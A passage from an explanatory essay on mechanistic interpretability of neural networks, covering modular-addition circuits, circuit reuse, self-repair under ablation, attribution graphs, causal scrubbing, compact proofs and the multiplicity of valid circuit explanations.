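
1. The input weights turn *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* into cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply and combine these to get cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
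3. The output weights give each possible answer the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*), which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other.
4. The network does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

A single value of *k* would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. If all five values count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

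A list of this network's parts would describe neurons whose activity rises and falls in waves as *a* and *b* change, but it would not show that the network adds. If the plus and minus signs in step 2 changed places, the same waves would give the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* − *b*), and the network would subtract. As with the four NAND gates, explaining the network's behaviour requires knowing both the parts and how they are combined.

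Nanda and colleagues checked the account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single value of *k*. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the network's very small error by only 3 per cent. If the account is right, the output should also depend on only ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each *k*. Keeping only those directions halved the error, and removing them made the network do worse than random guessing.

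This network comes close to near-decomposability. Its 433 neurons fall into groups by their value of *k*, each group affects the output only through its own waves, and the output is the sum of the groups' contributions. But a researcher can see the groups only after describing the activity as waves.

The account also explained why the network improved suddenly during training. For about 10,000 passes through the training data, the network did badly on pairs it had not seen, and then it quickly got better, a pattern called grokking. The researchers tested how well the network did with only the five values of *k* and found that the mechanism had been forming since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came later, when weight decay removed the answers the network had memorised.

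Later studies extended the result to other tasks and networks. Multiplication looked harder to explain because networks that had learned it seemed to use waves of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the networks with the wrong waves. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 if we keep only remainders after division by 7. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding the exponents. When analysed with waves suited to the exponents, the network uses a few frequencies and adds on a circle. This fits Simon's advice to find the right representation. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that generates pictures of the answers.

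The mechanism differs between networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the original transformers used between three and eight frequencies, and other researchers found different circuits after changing the training settings. The paper's aim is to find one abstract algorithm behind all these circuits.

### A circuit that works for two tasks

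Researchers cannot test a language model on every possible input, so they usually study one narrow task at a time. An explanation that held for only one task would be of little use. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tests whether knowledge of a circuit carries over from one task to another.

Merullo and colleagues started with a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit helps the model complete sentences such as "Matthew and Robert were at school, and Robert gave a ring to", where the next word should be "Matthew". Merullo's team found much the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Some attention heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Inhibition heads then reduce later heads' attention to that name, and mover heads copy the other name. A negative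 mover head also lowers the score of "Robert" directly.

In the second task, the model received a list of three coloured objects and had to give the colour of one. It always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78 per cent) mattered for both. The colour task used three other heads in place of the three inhibition heads and the negative mover. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of ruling out the wrong ones.

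This suggested a repair. The researchers forced the four unused heads to attend to the two wrong colours:

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on colours |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The accuracy figures alone are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers had to know the right answer to aim the heads, and the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The mover heads, which the researchers had not adjusted, provide better evidence. When the inhibition heads pointed at the wrong colours, the mover heads paid less attention to those colours and contributed about three times as much to the output, as expected from the circuit for names.

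Not every pair of tasks has such a high overlap. Merullo and colleagues mention a circuit for a "greater than" task, in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year. That circuit shares essentially no heads with the original name circuit.

### Training a network to come apart

Researchers can train a model so that its circuits are easier to separate, instead of looking for separate circuits in an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code and repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks and removed as much of each model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary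 models with the same overall prediction error.

One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where that output determines the closing mark.

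Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, a text of ten tokens falls below it with one opening bracket (0.1) and above it with two (0.2). In a text of 40 tokens, two brackets give an average of only 0.05, so the model should treat a nested list as flat and close it with one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that even the complete model made this mistake on long lists. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment.

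These predictions are the most convincing part of the study because they concern inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit. The trick also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests those models count brackets in a similar way.

However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even the bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, so the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Like Clune's evolved networks, these models could be separated into parts because the training penalised or removed connections, which ordinary training does not do.

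To study ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate activity between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

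### When removing a part changes nothing

Researchers often identify important components by ablation, which means removing a component and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. But later components often compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another made up for part of the loss, although the layers were otherwise loosely coupled. This happened even in models trained without randomly switching off units, a method that might encourage a network to develop backups.

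Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing how much an attention head's own output adds to the score of the correct next word (its direct effect) with how much that score changes when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. If they had made up the whole 0.5, an experimenter would have seen no effect and might have concluded that the head had no role.

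There are at least two ways for another component to compensate. It may be a backup that becomes active when the head is missing, or it may have been opposing the head all along:

| | Ablated head adds | Other component adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, before ablation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup, after ablation | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Opponent, before ablation | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Opponent, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

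In both cases the total falls by 0.3, although the head adds 1. Ablation correctly measures how the model performs without the head, but not what the head contributes when present.

A third cause is rescaling. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides its residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Suppose the stream is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the first number raises the correct word's score. Dividing by the length turns the 6 into 0.6. If we remove a head that supplied 1.5 of the 6, the stream becomes (4.5, 8), with length 9.18, and the first number becomes 0.49 after division. If the divisor had stayed at 10, it would have been 0.45. The smaller divisor recovers more than a quarter of the loss, even though no other component changed its output.

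Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete but varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes exceeded the original effect. They attributed perhaps 30 per cent of it to rescaling and some of the rest to small sets of opposing neurons. They doubted that one mechanism explained all the self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one explanation: opposition. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly over half of the verdict. They weakened this signal in steps and then reversed it, rather than only deleting it. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should stay constant for a while and then jump, whereas the opponent in the table should weaken in proportion to the signal,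 from −0.7 to −0.35 when half of it remains.

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it. A straight line fitted to three strengths of the signal predicted the responses at two others, with a typical error of 9 per cent of each component's range. The researchers could also partly predict from the weights alone which components would respond most strongly. In the cases they checked, rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response.

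This is good evidence that opposition is common, but it comes mainly from one task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that other tasks involve more than opposition. In the small model Pythia-410M, researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. Opposing heads gradually stopped opposing, while backup heads contributed more. The backup heads did not react when the researchers cut only their direct input from those ten heads, so they were probably responding to changes elsewhere in the model.

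Removing a network's main components before testing the others can reveal backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried this on GPT-2 Small, where eight backup heads for the name task were already known. When the researchers ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60 per cent of the time, little better than chance. When they first removed the three main mover heads and ranked the others by how much their effects grew, the figure rose to 94 per cent.

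Some circuit studies are still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they stand out even if ablation greatly underestimates their effects. A positive result is therefore more reliable than a negative one. An experimenter who sees no effect from ablating a component should also measure its direct contribution and ablate it together with others before deciding that it has no role.

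### What attribution graphs cover

Circuit studies of GPT-2 explain a narrow task in an old model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They could then draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, showing how the active features influenced one another and the answer.

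For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this in the real model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. They found several parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined. In addition problems, for instance, one set of features computes the last digit while another computes the approximate size of the answer.

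The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and the researchers say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the gap comes from the transcoder's mistakes. Wherever its output differs from the real model's, the graph includes an error node, which nobody can interpret, to supply the difference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains that these nodes are why the graph reproduces the model's answer exactly. The match is therefore not evidence that the features explain the answer. The review also describes an earlier set of feature circuits in which the parts that researchers had interpreted scored only 0.21 for faithfulness, and removing some of the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

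Two scores measure how much of a graph avoids error nodes. Completeness is the average share of each node's input that comes from readable nodes. Replacement is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer only through readable nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open version of the method, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for two small models. The best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement. Replacement is lower because errors build up along a path. If nine tenths of the input comes from readable nodes at every step, only about 59 per cent of the influence along a five-step path passes through readable nodes the whole way.

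Both scores also leave out attention. The method reuses the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph may show that the model copied a name from earlier in the text but not why it attended to that name. A high score also describes the transcoder, which may compute the same result differently from the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing the real model.

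Researchers can avoid error nodes by building the graph from the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that a graph using all of them has a replacement score of 1, but such a graph is far too large to follow. With only 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons and another did not. Whichever parts researchers choose, they have to leave something out to make the explanation short enough to understand.

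### Is a network like the microprocessor?

Some of these problems resemble those Jonas and Kording had with their chip. Its transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the screen, although they played no part in setting it. A feature's label can mislead similarly, because researchers usually choose it by looking at texts that activate the feature. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in Texas, but its connection with law had little to do with the answer "Austin".

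The heads that copy names are a closer parallel to the supposed Donkey Kong transistors. Researchers called them "name movers" because they found them in a task about names, but Merullo and colleagues showed that many of them also copy colours. In both cases, a general-purpose part looked specialised because the experimenters had tested so few tasks. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a damaged one, adds a difficulty that was absent from the chip, where lesions gave misleading results even without compensation.

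The analogy is weaker for what experimenters can do. Jonas and Kording deliberately limited themselves to neuroscientists' methods, and in their lesion study they recorded only whether a game started. Network researchers can measure small changes in the score of every possible answer. They can also replace one internal signal with another, as in the swap of Texas for California, and design inputs to separate two hypotheses. Nanda and colleagues could test all 12,769 inputs. Neuroscientists can also design stimuli to separate hypotheses and alter some signals in a living brain, but they cannot read and set every signal exactly.

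The microprocessor study is a good reason to distrust evidence from tuning and single ablations in networks, but not to expect better-designed experiments to fail. However, engineers knew how the chip worked and could recognise a wrong answer, an advantage that studies of large models lack.

### Should explanation start from the parts?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that complex systems are hard to explain from the bottom up. They believe years of work on mechanistic interpretability have failed to provide insight into AI's behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. They also point out that Google DeepMind gave its work on sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025.

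Knowing a network's components can explain some of its behaviour, so the charge of total failure is too strong. Gao and colleagues used their knowledge of a circuit to work out which lists would confuse a model, and Merullo and colleagues used theirs to explain why another model confused colours. The criticism has more force for large models. Lindsey and colleagues themselves report "massive complexity" behind simple answers, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude that finding features and circuits still falls short of a holistic understanding of networks.

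Simon's answer to complexity was to find larger parts that interact weakly. The groups of waves in the addition network show that training can produce such parts, so complexity alone does not rule out explaining a network through its parts. It is still unknown whether such parts account for most of the behaviour of larger models.

Gao and colleagues defend the ambitious aim of understanding a model's computations completely. They propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and using them to learn which circuits to look for in ordinary models. This would work only if both types of model solve problems in similar ways, and the shared bracket mistake is encouraging but slight evidence that they do. They admit that explanations of complex behaviour would be so large that people might need AI to understand them, and that more capable models may work in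 ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers chose a more pragmatic programme. They judge a method by whether it helps with a specific problem, not by how much of a model it explains. This approach is better suited to finding problems than to ruling them out, because a partial explanation can be enough to find one. For example, one path in an attribution graph may show that a model is using information it should ignore, but it cannot rule out the model using that information through another path. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations if it were used for a safety check.

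Lindsey and colleagues give a different reason for starting from the parts. Researchers can often test a hypothesis with simpler tools, but they may never think of the right one, and a graph can suggest mechanisms that nobody was looking for. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing them made the model end the line with "habit" instead.

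In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggested that a short description of a network's architecture, objective and learning rule may explain more than its trained parts do, since the weights may be too numerous to summarise. The addition network partly supports this idea. It has about 226,000 weights, but a paragraph is enough to describe how to train it. The training also explains why the network stopped memorising, since Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or a similar pressure. But nobody could infer the rotation on a circle from the training procedure, which also does not determine the number of frequencies.

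The training recipe gives an etiological explanation of the network, and the circuit gives a constitutive one. A researcher who wants to know why networks of a certain type tend to generalise may need only the recipe, but one who wants to predict that a long list will confuse a particular model needs the circuit or a lot of testing.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) draw two lessons from the philosophy of mechanism. Researchers should carefully study a model's behaviour, including where it breaks down, before and while they search for its parts, because the behaviour determines what the mechanism has to explain. They should also stop assuming that every network has one true decomposition, because mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms and different questions may call for different levels. On these grounds, Williams and colleagues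 reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist.

This is a good answer to the view that a mechanistic explanation must begin with the smallest parts, but it does not address the practical worry that no level may give an explanation both accurate and short. It also does not make all decompositions equally good. When researchers train a larger set of features, one general feature often splits into several specific ones, and many take this to mean that they have not yet found the true parts. Williams and colleagues suggest judging the alternatives by how well they support prediction and intervention. A single Texas feature may be enough to change a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", while a question about Texan law may need the more specific features.

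## How can one test whether an explanation from parts is enough?

Tests of an explanation by prediction and intervention vary widely in how hard they are to pass. The easiest establish only that something is a working part. Harder ones check a description of what one part does, and the hardest check a whole explanation at once.

### Is it a component?

Under the two-way test that Craver calls mutual manipulability, something counts as a component only if changing it affects the whole and changing the whole affects it. Engine walls and duplicated parts fail this test although they are components. Povich and Craver mention a rival definition by Couch that seems to cover both exceptions. On that definition, a component is a non-redundant member of some set of parts that together suffice for the behaviour, even if another set would also suffice. Each of two duplicate pumps then counts as a component,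 because each completes a set that works without the other pump.

Passing the test shows that a part matters, but a list of parts that all pass may still not explain the whole. In both the exclusive-or circuit and the latch, damaging any of the four gates changes what the circuit does, and running the circuit changes every gate's output. Testing each gate would therefore give the same list of components for both circuits.

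The same weakness affects tests that remove a whole group of parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that ablating the attention heads and MLP blocks in one task's circuit harms a second, unrelated task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit, largely because the circuits share the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons are more specific to their tasks, but only a small fraction of the neurons in each example's circuit recur from one example to the next. A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence for a circuit unless the experimenter also measures performance on other tasks.

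In 2002, the philosopher James Woodward added a stricter requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A rule must describe how each component behaves, and it must be possible to change one component's rule without changing the others'. The steam governor meets this requirement because fitting longer arms changes the angle at which they settle for each speed, but not how fast the engine runs at each valve setting. A brain that rewires itself after an injury may not meet it, because damage to one region changes how others respond. A neural network that repairs itself may still meet it, since a backup head may follow the same rule as before and only receive a different input.

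Single units in a neural network meet the requirement of independent changeability almost trivially, because a researcher can edit any weight and leave the rest alone. The requirement is harder to meet for features that share units, since changing the weights that compute one feature may alter another. The four gates meet it easily in both circuits. But Woodward also required a model to show how the output of the whole depends on its components, and the bag of gates does not show this. The minimal definition of a mechanism does not require independent changeability, so a system without it can still have a mechanism, though one that is harder to describe part by part.

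### Predicting, replacing and rebuilding

A good explanation should predict what happens in cases nobody has tried. New inputs alone are a weak test, because a purely phenomenal model such as the gas law can also predict their results. Predicting the effects of new interventions inside the system is a stronger test. Suppose someone holds G3's output at 1. In the exclusive-or circuit, G4 then inverts G2, so the output is 1 only when A is 1 and B is 0. In the latch, G3's output is the circuit's output, so it stays at 1. Nobody could work out this difference from the catalogue alone. Lazebnik's biologists failed a practical version of this test when they could not tell which parts of a mistuned radio to adjust.

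Researchers can also replace a part with a synthetic one that does only what the description says. If the whole still works, the description covers everything the rest of the system needs from that part. This tests the description of the part but not of how the parts are connected, since a NAND gate from another manufacturer would work equally well in the latch and the exclusive-or circuit.

In a neural network, even a successful replacement can mislead. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied a model of about 8,000 parameters trained to close quotations and brackets, and replaced some of its attention heads with short programs that determine which parts of the input to attend to. After some retraining the model closed them correctly again, but it had routed around the programs and no longer depended on them. When Somani changed the training to make the model depend on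 the replaced heads, the mechanism moved to a later head. A third method penalised such detours and replaced the later head as well, and the model then relied on the programs. A replacement is therefore informative only if removing it afterwards breaks the behaviour.

In a model the size of GPT-2 Small, Somani froze every weight outside the program so that training could not create a new path around it. An automatic solver then confirmed that a circuit with three connections chose the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that each connection was necessary for some of those prompts. The result is unusually firm, but it applies to a model that Somani had altered to make it checkable.

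Another test is to rebuild the behaviour using only the description of the parts. The description must include how the parts connect, so a list of them is not enough. With a complete wiring diagram, a builder can succeed without understanding the system. The simulator of the 6502 chip runs Donkey Kong correctly, for example, but someone can run it without knowing that the chip fetches and carries out instructions. A successful rebuild shows that the description is complete enough to reproduce the behaviour, and it is better evidence of understanding when the description is short.

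When researchers try to reproduce a network's behaviour using only some of its parts, they also have to decide what to do with the rest. They can set the omitted parts to zero, hold them at their average activity, or give them the activity they had on a random input. The choice can determine the result. In one comparison in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and resampling their activity led to completely conflicting conclusions about the same neurons.

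### Swapping activity between inputs

Some tests check what a part represents as well as whether it matters. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* explains one of them, the interchange intervention, with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers, stores the result in a hidden unit called L3, and then adds the third. The test has four steps:

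1. Run the network on 1, 3 and 5. It outputs 9, and L3 should represent 4.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. It outputs 15, and L3 should represent 9.
3. Run it on 1, 3 and 5 again, but replace L3's activity with its activity from the second run.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 5 = 14.

If L3 instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the swap would insert 11 and the output would be 12. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted answer, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score badly if it reaches the answers in some other way. A catalogue that lists L3 only as "responds to the first two numbers" cannot pass this test because it doesn't predict a particular output. The main practical difficulty is deciding which parts to test, since there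 are an enormous number of ways to match a large network's activity to the steps of an algorithm.

Causal scrubbing applies many swaps at once. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis as a claim about which swaps should make no difference, and then makes all of them. Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis says that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C is irrelevant. In simplified form, the method works as follows:

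1. Choose a random input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activity with its activity on another input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. Replace B's activity in the same way, using a different input that agrees about the second number.
4. Replace C's activity with its activity on any input at all.
5. Treat whatever feeds into A and B similarly, back to the original inputs. A should need only the first number, so the other two numbers that reach it can come from anywhere.
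6. Repeat with many random choices and measure how well the patched network performs.

If the hypothesis is right, performance should not change. Redwood Research tried this on a small network that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It measured performance on a scale from 0, the result when the labels are shuffled, to 100 per cent, the network's normal performance. A hypothesis about how two heads compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets recovered 88 per cent. A hypothesis about how a third head checks the nesting recovered 84 per cent, and the two hypotheses together recovered 72 per cent.

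The method gave worse results for a popular account of induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting what followed it. The simplest version of the account recovered only 35 per cent of performance. When the researchers let information reach the heads by several more routes, the figure rose to 86 per cent.

A false hypothesis can still score well. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which one a part detects. A hypothesis may also omit a part that interferes with the behaviour, in which case scrambling that part improves performance and hides other gaps. Even a hypothesis with almost no content can score 100 per cent. For example, the hypothesis that every part's exact activity matters permits no real swaps, so the network runs as usual. A complete catalogue could pass this way. The score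 therefore means little unless one also considers how much the hypothesis allows the experimenter to change.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later judged that its main contribution was negative results, which led Redwood Research to give up interpretability work a few months later. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models, and recommended judging methods by their performance on practical tasks instead. Another commenter replied that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under scrubbing, which is compatible with Shlegeris's view because the addition network is a toy model.

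### Shorter proofs from better explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how much an explanation leaves out. They used explanations to prove that a network answers correctly at least a certain share of the time. Their networks received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. Each network had a single attention head, which gave any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and copied whatever it attended to.

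There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding. At the other extreme, anyone can prove without calculation that the accuracy is at least 0. An explanation is useful if it allows a proof that is much shorter than the first and guarantees much more than the second. The team trained 151 networks and tried 102 ways of constructing a proof. Four of them gave these average results:

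| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some terms hardly vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because of how the network's attention and copying combine. If the network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on more varied sequences made from the same numbers. The last two rows show the value of understanding more directly. Their proofs are about equally long, but the one that uses an extra fact about the network guarantees twice as much.

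Causal scrubbing gives the unexplained parts random values, whereas a proof has to assume the worst values they could take. A high guarantee is therefore strong evidence that the explanation has captured what matters. Someone with only a catalogue of exact weights and activations has to run every input. The catalogue can still support a perfect guarantee, but the length of the proof shows that an account of how the weights and activations combine is missing.

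Assuming the worst case also makes small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the errors they had to allow for were orders of magnitude larger than the real ones, so the proof gave no useful guarantee. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why a network's small errors do not build up.

Suppose an explanation divides a process into twenty stages and describes each correctly for 95 per cent of inputs, and any wrong stage makes the final prediction wrong. If errors at different stages are independent, the final prediction will be right for about 36 per cent of inputs.

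| Where the errors fall | Final predictions that are right |
|---|---|
| All stages fail on the same inputs | 95% |
| Each stage fails independently | 36% |
| Each stage fails on a different twentieth of the inputs | 0% |

The middle figure is 0.95²⁰. If errors are independent, each stage would have to be right 99.7 per cent of the time for the whole chain to reach 95 per cent. Someone who tested the stages one by one would get twenty good results but could not tell which row applied. This is a good reason to test all the claims in an explanation together, as causal scrubbing does. In the bracket network, the two hypotheses fell short by 12 and 16 points separately, and by the sum, 28 points, when Redwood Research tested them together.

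### How far the proofs have scaled

Nanda and colleagues described what goes into and comes out of the MLP layer of their addition network, but not how the layer turns one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this step for a related network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Each neuron in effect calculates the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds up the rectangles to approximate the whole area. With this description, the team could calculate an upper bound on the layer's error without trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

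Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations of 100 networks they had trained to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. For roughly half of the networks, the proofs guaranteed nothing, and inspection showed that many of these networks worked differently from how the explanation described. Proofs based on an earlier explanation by Stander and colleagues guaranteed nothing for any of the networks.

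Stander's team supported their explanation with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the effects went in the same direction as before. The interventions could therefore have counted against the explanation, but results that agreed with it supported it only weakly. A failed proof is also inconclusive, because its writer may have made more pessimistic assumptions than necessary. The earlier explanation did identify real properties of single neurons, but it did not explain how the neurons combine to give the answer.

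Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each type of network, which *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to proofs for larger networks. The paper describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a separately trained network that represents activity in many layers with one set of features. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gives a useful guarantee for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, that a finding about one input also holds for similar inputs. Its multi-layer method has reached four layers, in a synthetic transformer. Proofs of this kind are therefore a long way from covering a commercial language model.

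### When several explanations pass

An explanation can pass a test that incompatible explanations also pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to try every sub-network, and 85 of these always gave the right answer when run alone. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per sub-network, or 45,543 in all.

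They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are many ways to compute exclusive-or, such as checking for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tested two of the 56 formulas they had listed. Each formula passed every interchange intervention in at least one place in the network, and there were 159 places where one or the other did.

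The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

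These numbers partly reflect how easy the tests were to pass. Exclusive-or has only four combinations of inputs and a yes-or-no answer, so many descriptions will fit. Even if a sub-network can produce the behaviour alone, the full network may rely on something else. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also consider accepting more than one explanation, since an explanation may be good enough for prediction and control without being the only one. They accept that large language models may differ from their toy networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

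The evidence from larger models is mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour if the network is roughly linear in the relevant region. Sometimes the network actually uses more than one circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of the language model Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways produced the answer at the same time. Two explanations that name different pathways in such a model could both be correct but incomplete.

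The search method also affects which parts an experimenter finds. In a chain where every part is necessary, corrupting any one part breaks the behaviour, so an experimenter who corrupts them one at a time finds them all. If the experimenter instead corrupts the whole chain and restores one part at a time, only restoring the last part brings the behaviour back, because restoring an earlier part leaves the later ones corrupted.

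*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter for the name task in GPT-2 Small. Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. He converted each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared no more than about 4 per cent of their connections.

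How to score a circuit was the most influential choice, but agreeing on it lowered the disagreement only to 59 per cent. For circuits of equal size, the disagreement was 27 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits, so the methods do find something real. The study covers one model and one task, but that task has the best-known circuit.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* gives some reason for optimism. In three families of language models, it tests every subset of the neurons that seem to produce an answer. Other groups of neurons that would also be enough to produce the answer are common when a model is uncertain, and rarer when it strongly favours one answer. The number of rival explanations may therefore depend on the behaviour, and researchers can measure that number instead of assuming there is only one explanation.

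### Systems whose answer is known

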